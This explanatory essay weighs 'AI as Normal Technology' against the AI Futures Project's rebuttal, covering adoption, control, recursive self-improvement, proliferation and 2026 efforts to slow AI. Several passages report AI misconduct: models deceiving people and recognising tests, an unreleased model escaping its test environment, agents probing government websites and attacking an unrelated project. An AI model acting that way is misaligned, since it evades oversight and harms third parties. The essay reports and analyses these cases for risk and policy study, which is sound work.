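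A normal technology can still be very dangerous by some measures. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI might one day kill as many people as cars do, but it would add little to the risk of extinction. They worry more about inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and damage to democracy.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, as people, companies and laws adapt to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and harms come mainly from use, so they expect even a sudden jump in capabilities to affect the world gradually.

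The argument's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification did little for productivity. Factories gained much only after their owners rearranged their layouts around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool from the software company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,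 so the test data partly revealed which patients had sepsis.

Learning is also slower when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could put them on real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

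Finally, many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons like Bostrom's between people and gorillas because they think people owe their power more to knowledge and tools than to their brains. They conclude that people should watch how much power an AI system has, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and can stop even a very capable system from gaining too much.

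They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to a good program, because fast calculation decides the game. They expect few real tasks to be like that. They predict AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting elections and other political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

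However, the history of tools can support the opposite conclusion. If people became powerful by using tools and organising others, an AI agent that can write software, spend money and hire people could become powerful in the same way. The argument therefore depends on people limiting what such agents can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system only the access it needs. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or a faster and less safe competitor would win. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, and they expect companies to pay for it because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable.

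### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would make the companies that build and use AI responsible for preventing accidents, and would add regulation where the market gives those companies too little reason to prevent them. They concede that this might fail if one company were so large that its mistakes could bring down civilisation before it went bankrupt.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes arms races, in which competitors cut back on safety to get ahead, as an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all did this until regulators made them bear more of the cost of the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo became the market leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. The paper gives social media as a counterexample, because nobody could easily prove which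 harms came from the companies' recommendation software, and regulators were slow to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, because the damage from a power station accident falls mainly on the country that has it. Chernobyl fits this only partly, since its fallout spread over much of Europe. Software accidents are even less local. In the British government's cybersecurity exercise of July 2026, an agent attacked a software project that had nothing to do with the exercise.

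Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and it would need a deeper study. That is reasonable for one essay, but it is a serious gap in any ranking of dangers. The Minab school strike, the deadliest recent case in which AI may have played a part, was a military operation.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes relying mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters, to prevent misuse, because a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster.

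Narayanan and Kapoor consider misalignment the most speculative of the catastrophic risks. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system so much power without first trying it on smaller jobs. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be sent back to its designers. In September 2026, OpenAI decided to cancel a model that had done badly in safety tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

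Trials give little protection if a system behaves well only while it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems sometimes deceive people, but call this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. These are real advantages, but recent systems can recognise when they are being tested.

Several of that year's incidents also happened during testing, before any customer had the model. This is some evidence against the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent a live internet connection is a kind of deployment, and that the incidents did little lasting damage.

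### Risks that may be zero

In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2% reflected only what astronomers did not know about that path, and further observations soon removed almost all of the uncertainty. An analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends largely on decisions and accidents that have not happened yet, and no observation made now could settle it.

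Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and research could find out. By this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk and catastrophic misalignment is one, but nuclear war is not. They add that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restrictions that reasonable people could reject.

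But someone who has to decide today, with no chance to learn more, has no reason to give a risk that may be zero less weight than a known risk of the same expected size. Suppose that two dangers would each kill a million people if they occurred. The first has a known probability of 2%, while the second is equally likely to have a probability of 0% or 4%. Both have an overall probability of 2% and an expected toll of 20,000 deaths.

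The difference between a known danger and an uncertain one matters when there is time to find out whether the uncertain one is real. Suppose protection against either costs $10 billion, the uncertain danger has a 50% chance of being real, and a $1 billion study would show whether it is. A government facing the uncertain danger can pay for the study and buy protection only if needed, which costs $6 billion on average. This is a reason to do research first, provided that the answer arrives while protection is still possible.

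If those are yearly probabilities, the known danger has an 87% chance of striking at least once in a century, while the uncertain one has a 49% chance, because there is an even chance that it can never strike. The uncertain danger's estimated probability also falls with each year that passes without a disaster, from 2% to about 1.2% after 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction can therefore change the probability of disaster over a long period, but once we have calculated that probability correctly, we have no reason to discount it again.

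Astronomers measured the path of the asteroid YR4 from a safe distance, seven years before its possible impact. By contrast, the most direct way to find out whether a superhuman AI system would turn against people is to build one, and the results of safer experiments on weaker systems may not carry over. The risk from AI also depends partly on choices that companies and governments have yet to make, as the risk of nuclear war does.

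The danger of nuclear war is also partly speculative. Research could settle the physical questions behind the dispute over soot, and may show that some wars carry no risk of severe cooling. If this kind of uncertainty justified giving AI catastrophe a low priority, it would also justify giving nuclear winter a low priority.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly surpass people. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their theses.

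| Thesis | Objection |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace, not the most careful ones |
| The need to learn in the real world limits AI's progress | Teenagers learn to drive in months, so future AI may need far less experience than today's |
| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | Nothing suggests that the best human performance is the highest possible |
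| People can control AI without aligning it | Ordinary security would not stop an opponent as skilled as a national spy agency |
| Speculative risks can have a lower priority | Estimates of nuclear war also rest on judgement, and uncertainty is no evidence of safety |
| Dangers that are far off can wait | A crisis due in 25 or 50 years may need preparation now |

Some of these objections are stronger than others. A teenager learning to drive has already spent 16 years watching how people and objects move, so the lessons provide only a small part of the necessary experience. On superintelligence, the two sides partly address different questions. The AI Futures Project argues that evolution did not push human abilities to their limit, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have modern tools, including AI.

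The dispute over how fast AI is being adopted is more about facts. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that such figures often include mundane tasks. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

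These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on ordinary users, but the AI Futures Project's scenario depends on rapid adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies are lightly regulated, know their own models best and can use a new one as soon as it works. The project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. The US military depends on models from civilian companies, so a government that fears falling behind China may hesitate to regulate those companies.

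On speculative risk, the AI Futures Project points out that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but sees this as a difference of degree.

Its other example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a global disaster, while others thought this forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions. The pessimists were right, and waiting for proof did harm. One correct warning does not show how often such warnings come true, and the project itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But its point is only that people who don't know whether they are safe should not act as if they were.

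Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help whichever side is right, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project calls the two men "maybe 75% allies". The two groups disagree mainly about measures that would reduce one danger but increase another. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make a superintelligence easier to contain, but it would concentrate power, which is one of the main dangers if AI is a normal technology.

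### Software in 2026

Programming is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument, because programmers adopted AI early and can measure what they produce. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

We should expect a gap like this if AI speeds up only one part of a job. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and testing, planning and approval make up the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), the same team can release about 30% more software. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more. These limits would loosen if AI also took over testing and planning and did them faster.

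Slow economic effects cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expected them. In the joint statement *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), members of the two groups agreed that AI would behave mostly like a normal technology until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrived, and that AI systems would still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. They disagree about what happens if AI automates AI research.

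### AI doing AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce superintelligence within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted in 2025 that recursive self-improvement was close. They also argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

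AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic's Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That share is weak evidence of how much faster research goes, since people may still decide what to build and check whether it works.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff sorted a sample of about 15,000 tasks from internal records into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. "Led" means that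 AI did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. No category was fully automated, but Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of the work. Anthropic was about to sell shares and relied on its own product to rate how much of the work that product did. The rise from February is probably better evidence than the 26%, because a constant bias in the ratings would affect both months.

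*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week outside study of the same question by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

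Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and was about to go public. But METR has not accepted all of the company's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

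People who fear rapid self-improvement find METR's estimate alarming. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a simple extrapolation leads to full self-improvement in less than a year. But the estimate comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, whereas research also requires choosing good questions and recognising when an idea has failed.

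In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those abilities directly. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on tiny data sets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When other AI systems criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

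Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the drafts. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, also have a view to defend. But the team saw nearly all of the same failures when it repeated one of the experiments with a model from another company.

Other groups have reached similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training method as good as one that people had recently discovered, and the best attempts achieved 15% of its gains. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 research tasks in December 2026. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working starting point and the best possible score. The best possible score was often perfection, which people might not reach either, so this figure doesn't show how the model compares with a human researcher.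 OpenAI's own figures are mixed. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models.

METR's estimate is compatible with the failed papers, because agents that are bad at choosing research questions can still make researchers faster by writing code and running experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor can claim that people still supply the judgement, and that wider use of AI has changed the economy less than the growth in its abilities would suggest, while the AI Futures Project can claim that AI is already speeding up its own development, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to this continuing over the next year.

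Narayanan and Kapoor have since given self-improvement more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk in July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement causes a sharp break with the past, though he did not expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work. By November, measuring progress towards self-improvement was at the top of their new non-profit's research agenda. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can score and on open-ended tasks.

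If that gap closes, slow adoption elsewhere will give less protection. A hospital can wait years before trusting a new system with its patients, but an AI company can immediately start using the same system to develop its next model. And if research goes twice as fast, then in the three years it might take to write a law, AI will make what used to be six years of progress.

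## What keeps a dangerous technology in check

If AI develops faster than governments can write laws, other limits on a dangerous technology matter more. A disaster is less likely if few people can get the technology, if others can defend themselves against it, or if the people able to build it decide not to.

### How many people could cause a disaster

Suppose that each of n countries, companies or people independently has the same probability, p, of causing a disaster in a given year. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one starting a war would be about 0.9% per year. If a thousand equally risky countries and groups had the weapons, it would be about 63%.

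| Number with access | Yearly total if each has a 0.1% chance | Yearly total if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the total at 0.9% with a thousand actors instead of nine, each would have to be about 110 times less likely to cause a disaster. Most individuals probably are that much less likely to, since hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. But the few who do can account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose ten million people can use a technology, and one in a million of them would try to cause a disaster, each with a 10% chance of succeeding per year. Only ten people would try, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 65% a year. Bostrom's thought experiment about nuclear bombs that anyone could make at home relies on the same arithmetic.

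The formula assumes independence, meaning that one actor causing a disaster doesn't change the chance that another will. This is rarely true. Nuclear powers react to one another, and after a first attack with a new weapon, governments everywhere would tighten their controls.

Uncertainty about p also breaks the independence assumption, because it affects every actor at once, just as it affects every year of a speculative risk. If p is equally likely to be 0% or 0.2%, the total for a thousand actors is 43%, compared with 63% if p is known to be 0.1%.

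Companies that use the same AI model share a risk, because a fault from its training would be present in every copy. If a thousand companies each had an independent 0.1% chance of a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. If they all used the same model, that chance might be much closer to 0.1%, but the fault could cause trouble in a thousand places at the same time.

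### Uranium, laboratory skill and chips

Nuclear weapons require scarce material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough, so the requirement has fallen by only about a third in 80 years. Making plutonium takes a reactor and enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, both expensive and hard to hide. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but even now only nine do.

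AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes international controls on nuclear materials as an export cartel. Such a cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere.

Biology has no such material. By 2017 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had rebuilt the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. The main obstacle is skill. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo and harmed nobody, because it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. Two years later the cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent.

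The need for skill is a weaker barrier to a dangerous technology than the need for uranium. People can teach skill to one another, universities have good reasons to spread it, and inspectors can't count it as they would a stockpile. But a beginner can't acquire it quickly by theft.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates their design. AI Frontiers accepts that this supply chain is concentrated but doubts that it can be a lasting barrier. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Developers also keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, it would fall to about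 a thousandth in ten years, while a bomb would still need kilograms of plutonium.

Controls on chips can therefore delay access more easily than they can prevent it. The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Two extra years would help if that was long enough to build a defence, but would achieve little if nobody worked on one.

Open-weight models weaken the barrier further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer. Once a developer publishes the weights, a shortage of training chips no longer limits who can use that model or, with some retraining, remove its safeguards.

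Such models are already in ordinary use. In November, Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that a congressional investigation had named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among the American companies using Chinese models of this kind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which led the investigation, found that the models perform nearly as well as the best and that much of their use is hard to track. The committee was concerned about dependence on China and warned that removing the models later would take years and cost billions of dollars. But its findings also bear on the risk of catastrophe, because they mean that nobody knows the value of n in the formula. If officials can't tell which companies are using a model to answer customers' questions, they have little hope of finding a small group that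 is using one to plan an attack.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that gap persists and Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, then within roughly a year anyone with enough chips will be able to run a model about as capable as today's strongest.

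Governments have few ways to control open-weight AI models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, so export controls have to act at other points in the chain. Supreme Court rulings have also left the US federal government little room to regulate these models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

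A published model also reaches hospitals, banks and programmers who want to protect their systems. Wider access therefore makes the world more dangerous only if the technology helps attackers more than defenders.

### Whether defenders can keep up

The offence-defence balance is how cheaply a technology lets people attack compared with how cheaply it lets others protect themselves. If a defender must spend ten dollars to counter each dollar an attacker spends, the balance favours attack. The balance differs greatly between missiles, germs and software.

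Missile defence is the hardest of the three. The main American system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors, which have hit their targets in just over half of their tests. Suppose each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, independently of the others, and operators fire four at every warhead. Each warhead then has about a 4% chance of getting through. But 44 interceptors are enough for only 11 warheads, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of them gets through. Russia has more than 1,500 warheads on its long-range weapons. An attacker can also add decoys such as balloons, which follow the same path as a warhead in the vacuum of space.

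Better missile defences might not make people safer. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them, partly because each side was likely to answer the other's interceptors by building more missiles. Nuclear safety has depended mainly on deterrence rather than defence.

Vaccination can be a very successful defence against disease. It eliminated smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and nobody has caught it since 1978. But a vaccine for a new disease takes time. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Britain approved the first widely used vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, about 11 months after the sequence was released.

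An international coalition that funds vaccines wants to cut the time it takes to develop one to 100 days. Suppose an epidemic starts with one case, each person infects two others, and each generation of infections takes five days. After 100 days, the twentieth generation would have more than a million new cases. If isolation and masks cut the average number of people each person infects to 1.2, that generation would have about 38. A vaccine is therefore a much better defence when people can slow the disease while they wait for it.

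Software is easier to defend than people because a correction, or patch, is easy to copy, so one programmer's work can protect every machine that runs the program. But somebody has to install the patch on each machine. The Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a flaw for which Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, so anyone who delays installing it may be in more danger than before.

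AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance between offense and defense can shift as both sides invest more, even if neither side's investment grows faster than the other's. One of their examples is a land invasion. When armies are small, defenders can't cover the whole border, and adding troops to both sides helps the invader exploit the gaps. Once the defenders have enough troops to cover the border, further growth on both sides helps the defenders more.

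They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × q × (1 − q) on average. If both sides find 10% of the flaws, attackers have 9 to use. If both find half, attackers have 25. The number falls back to 9 when both find 90%, and to about 1 when both find 99%.

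AI that finds flaws could therefore make computers less safe for some years and then much safer, without any change in who has the better tools. But an attacker may need only one flaw. If both sides find 99% of the flaws, there is a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw remains. If both find 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that defenders fix everything they find. Defenders would do better if they got each new tool first, because they could fix the flaws it reveals before attackers could use it to find them.

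This argument is less reassuring for nuclear weapons and disease. Despite more spending on both sides, missile defence still cannot stop a large attack, because extra warheads and decoys are cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. Defenders can stop a disease, as they did with smallpox, but they must protect millions of people against something that an attacker needs to release only once.

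When the danger is the AI system itself, a company that discovers a fault in a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw the model for all its customers at once. Nobody can do that for downloaded copies, which will keep the fault until their owners replace them.

### When people have held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the prospects of AI, lists technologies that people declined to pursue or pursued much less than they could have. She uses the list to dispute a common objection to slowing AI, that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology. Her examples include human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, geoengineering, nuclear power, fracking and new recreational drugs. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

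Grace argues that people often leave something valuable undone, sometimes for decades and without a treaty, though she doesn't claim that all this restraint was wise. For example, a country might expect to gain a healthier population from genetic changes to embryos, yet none has pursued them on a large scale. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

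The list has limits as evidence about AI. Grace chose cases of restraint and did not count failed attempts at it, so the list shows that restraint is possible but not how often it works. Some of the restraint was also local. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China kept building new ones. This spared Germany the risk of an accident at a German reactor, but if a technology threatens everyone, one country's restraint protects nobody unless others follow.

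Attempts to hold back the atomic bomb began before it existed. In the late 1930s the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret. According to Hatz, an earlier study by Grace found that he had limited success at best. After the war, the Baruch Plan proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Research that Hatz reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

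The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, did much better. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and got help with peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left, but nearly every other country has kept to the treaty. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining.

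One reason, according to the research in Hatz's review, is that by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both gained by keeping other countries from getting the bomb. In 1946 only the United States had it, and the Soviet Union was catching up. This suggests that the leaders in a technology can agree most easily when neither is ahead, although by then both may already have the dangerous technology. The treaty also depended on the scarcity of uranium and plutonium, which gave inspectors something to track.

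The most successful agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of these chemicals. Several things made this easier than giving up a weapon. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, was already working on substitutes. Members stopped buying the chemicals from countries that hadn't joined, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after China acted against the producers.

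Restraint in biotechnology has had fewer of these advantages. Mirror bacteria have safer substitutes, but the 1972 ban on biological weapons included no way to detect violations.

AI lacks most of what made the Montreal Protocol work. No substitute offers the same profits or military uses, and a country that breaks an agreement may gain a great deal. Violations are also harder to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 1987 treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model will do harm.

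An agreement could rely on something easier to measure, such as the number of chips in a data centre. Hatz describes one proposal, "Chips for Peace", modelled on "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips and other inputs to non-members. This would work only while access to chips limits AI development. Agreements can also expire, as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

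### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

The companies building AI say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Research that Hatz reviews suggests that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to put immature systems into use sooner.

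Some companies have slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused some training over the summer after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In late September it announced another pause after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

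The second pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes may matter more than the short pause itself. The pause shows that a company can briefly stop training without falling behind its competitors, though a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

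Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

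The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days but suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can apply what it learns in the meantime when pretraining begins in January.

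The estimate comes from a highly uncertain model of AI progress, and Lifland's group favours a much longer pause. The estimate also measures only how much later dangerous systems will arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause will have done some good even if it barely delays those systems.

Waiting before using a new model may slow progress more than waiting before training one. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on improving AI until 14 days after its training ends. Lifland estimates that if this continued while AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The delays add up because each new model is subject to the wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI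 by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Critics think delays of this size are far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver should stop.

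The US government has intervened more forcefully, though mainly in the release of models. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for government oversight of advanced models, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) criticised it for leaving participation voluntary. A week later the government ordered a halt to foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

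Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. By October the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A secret rule may restrain companies, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it to the most dangerous models or to companies they dislike.

Mythos and Fable could be withdrawn because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. No government could have recalled an open-weight model in the same way. Controls on releases also don't prevent harm that occurs before release, and several of the year's worst incidents involved models still in testing. Amodei has proposed a law that would let the government block training and internal use as well.

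President Trump has shown little interest in slowing AI development. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. A few days later, he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the terms amounted to pressing ahead while the companies policed themselves.

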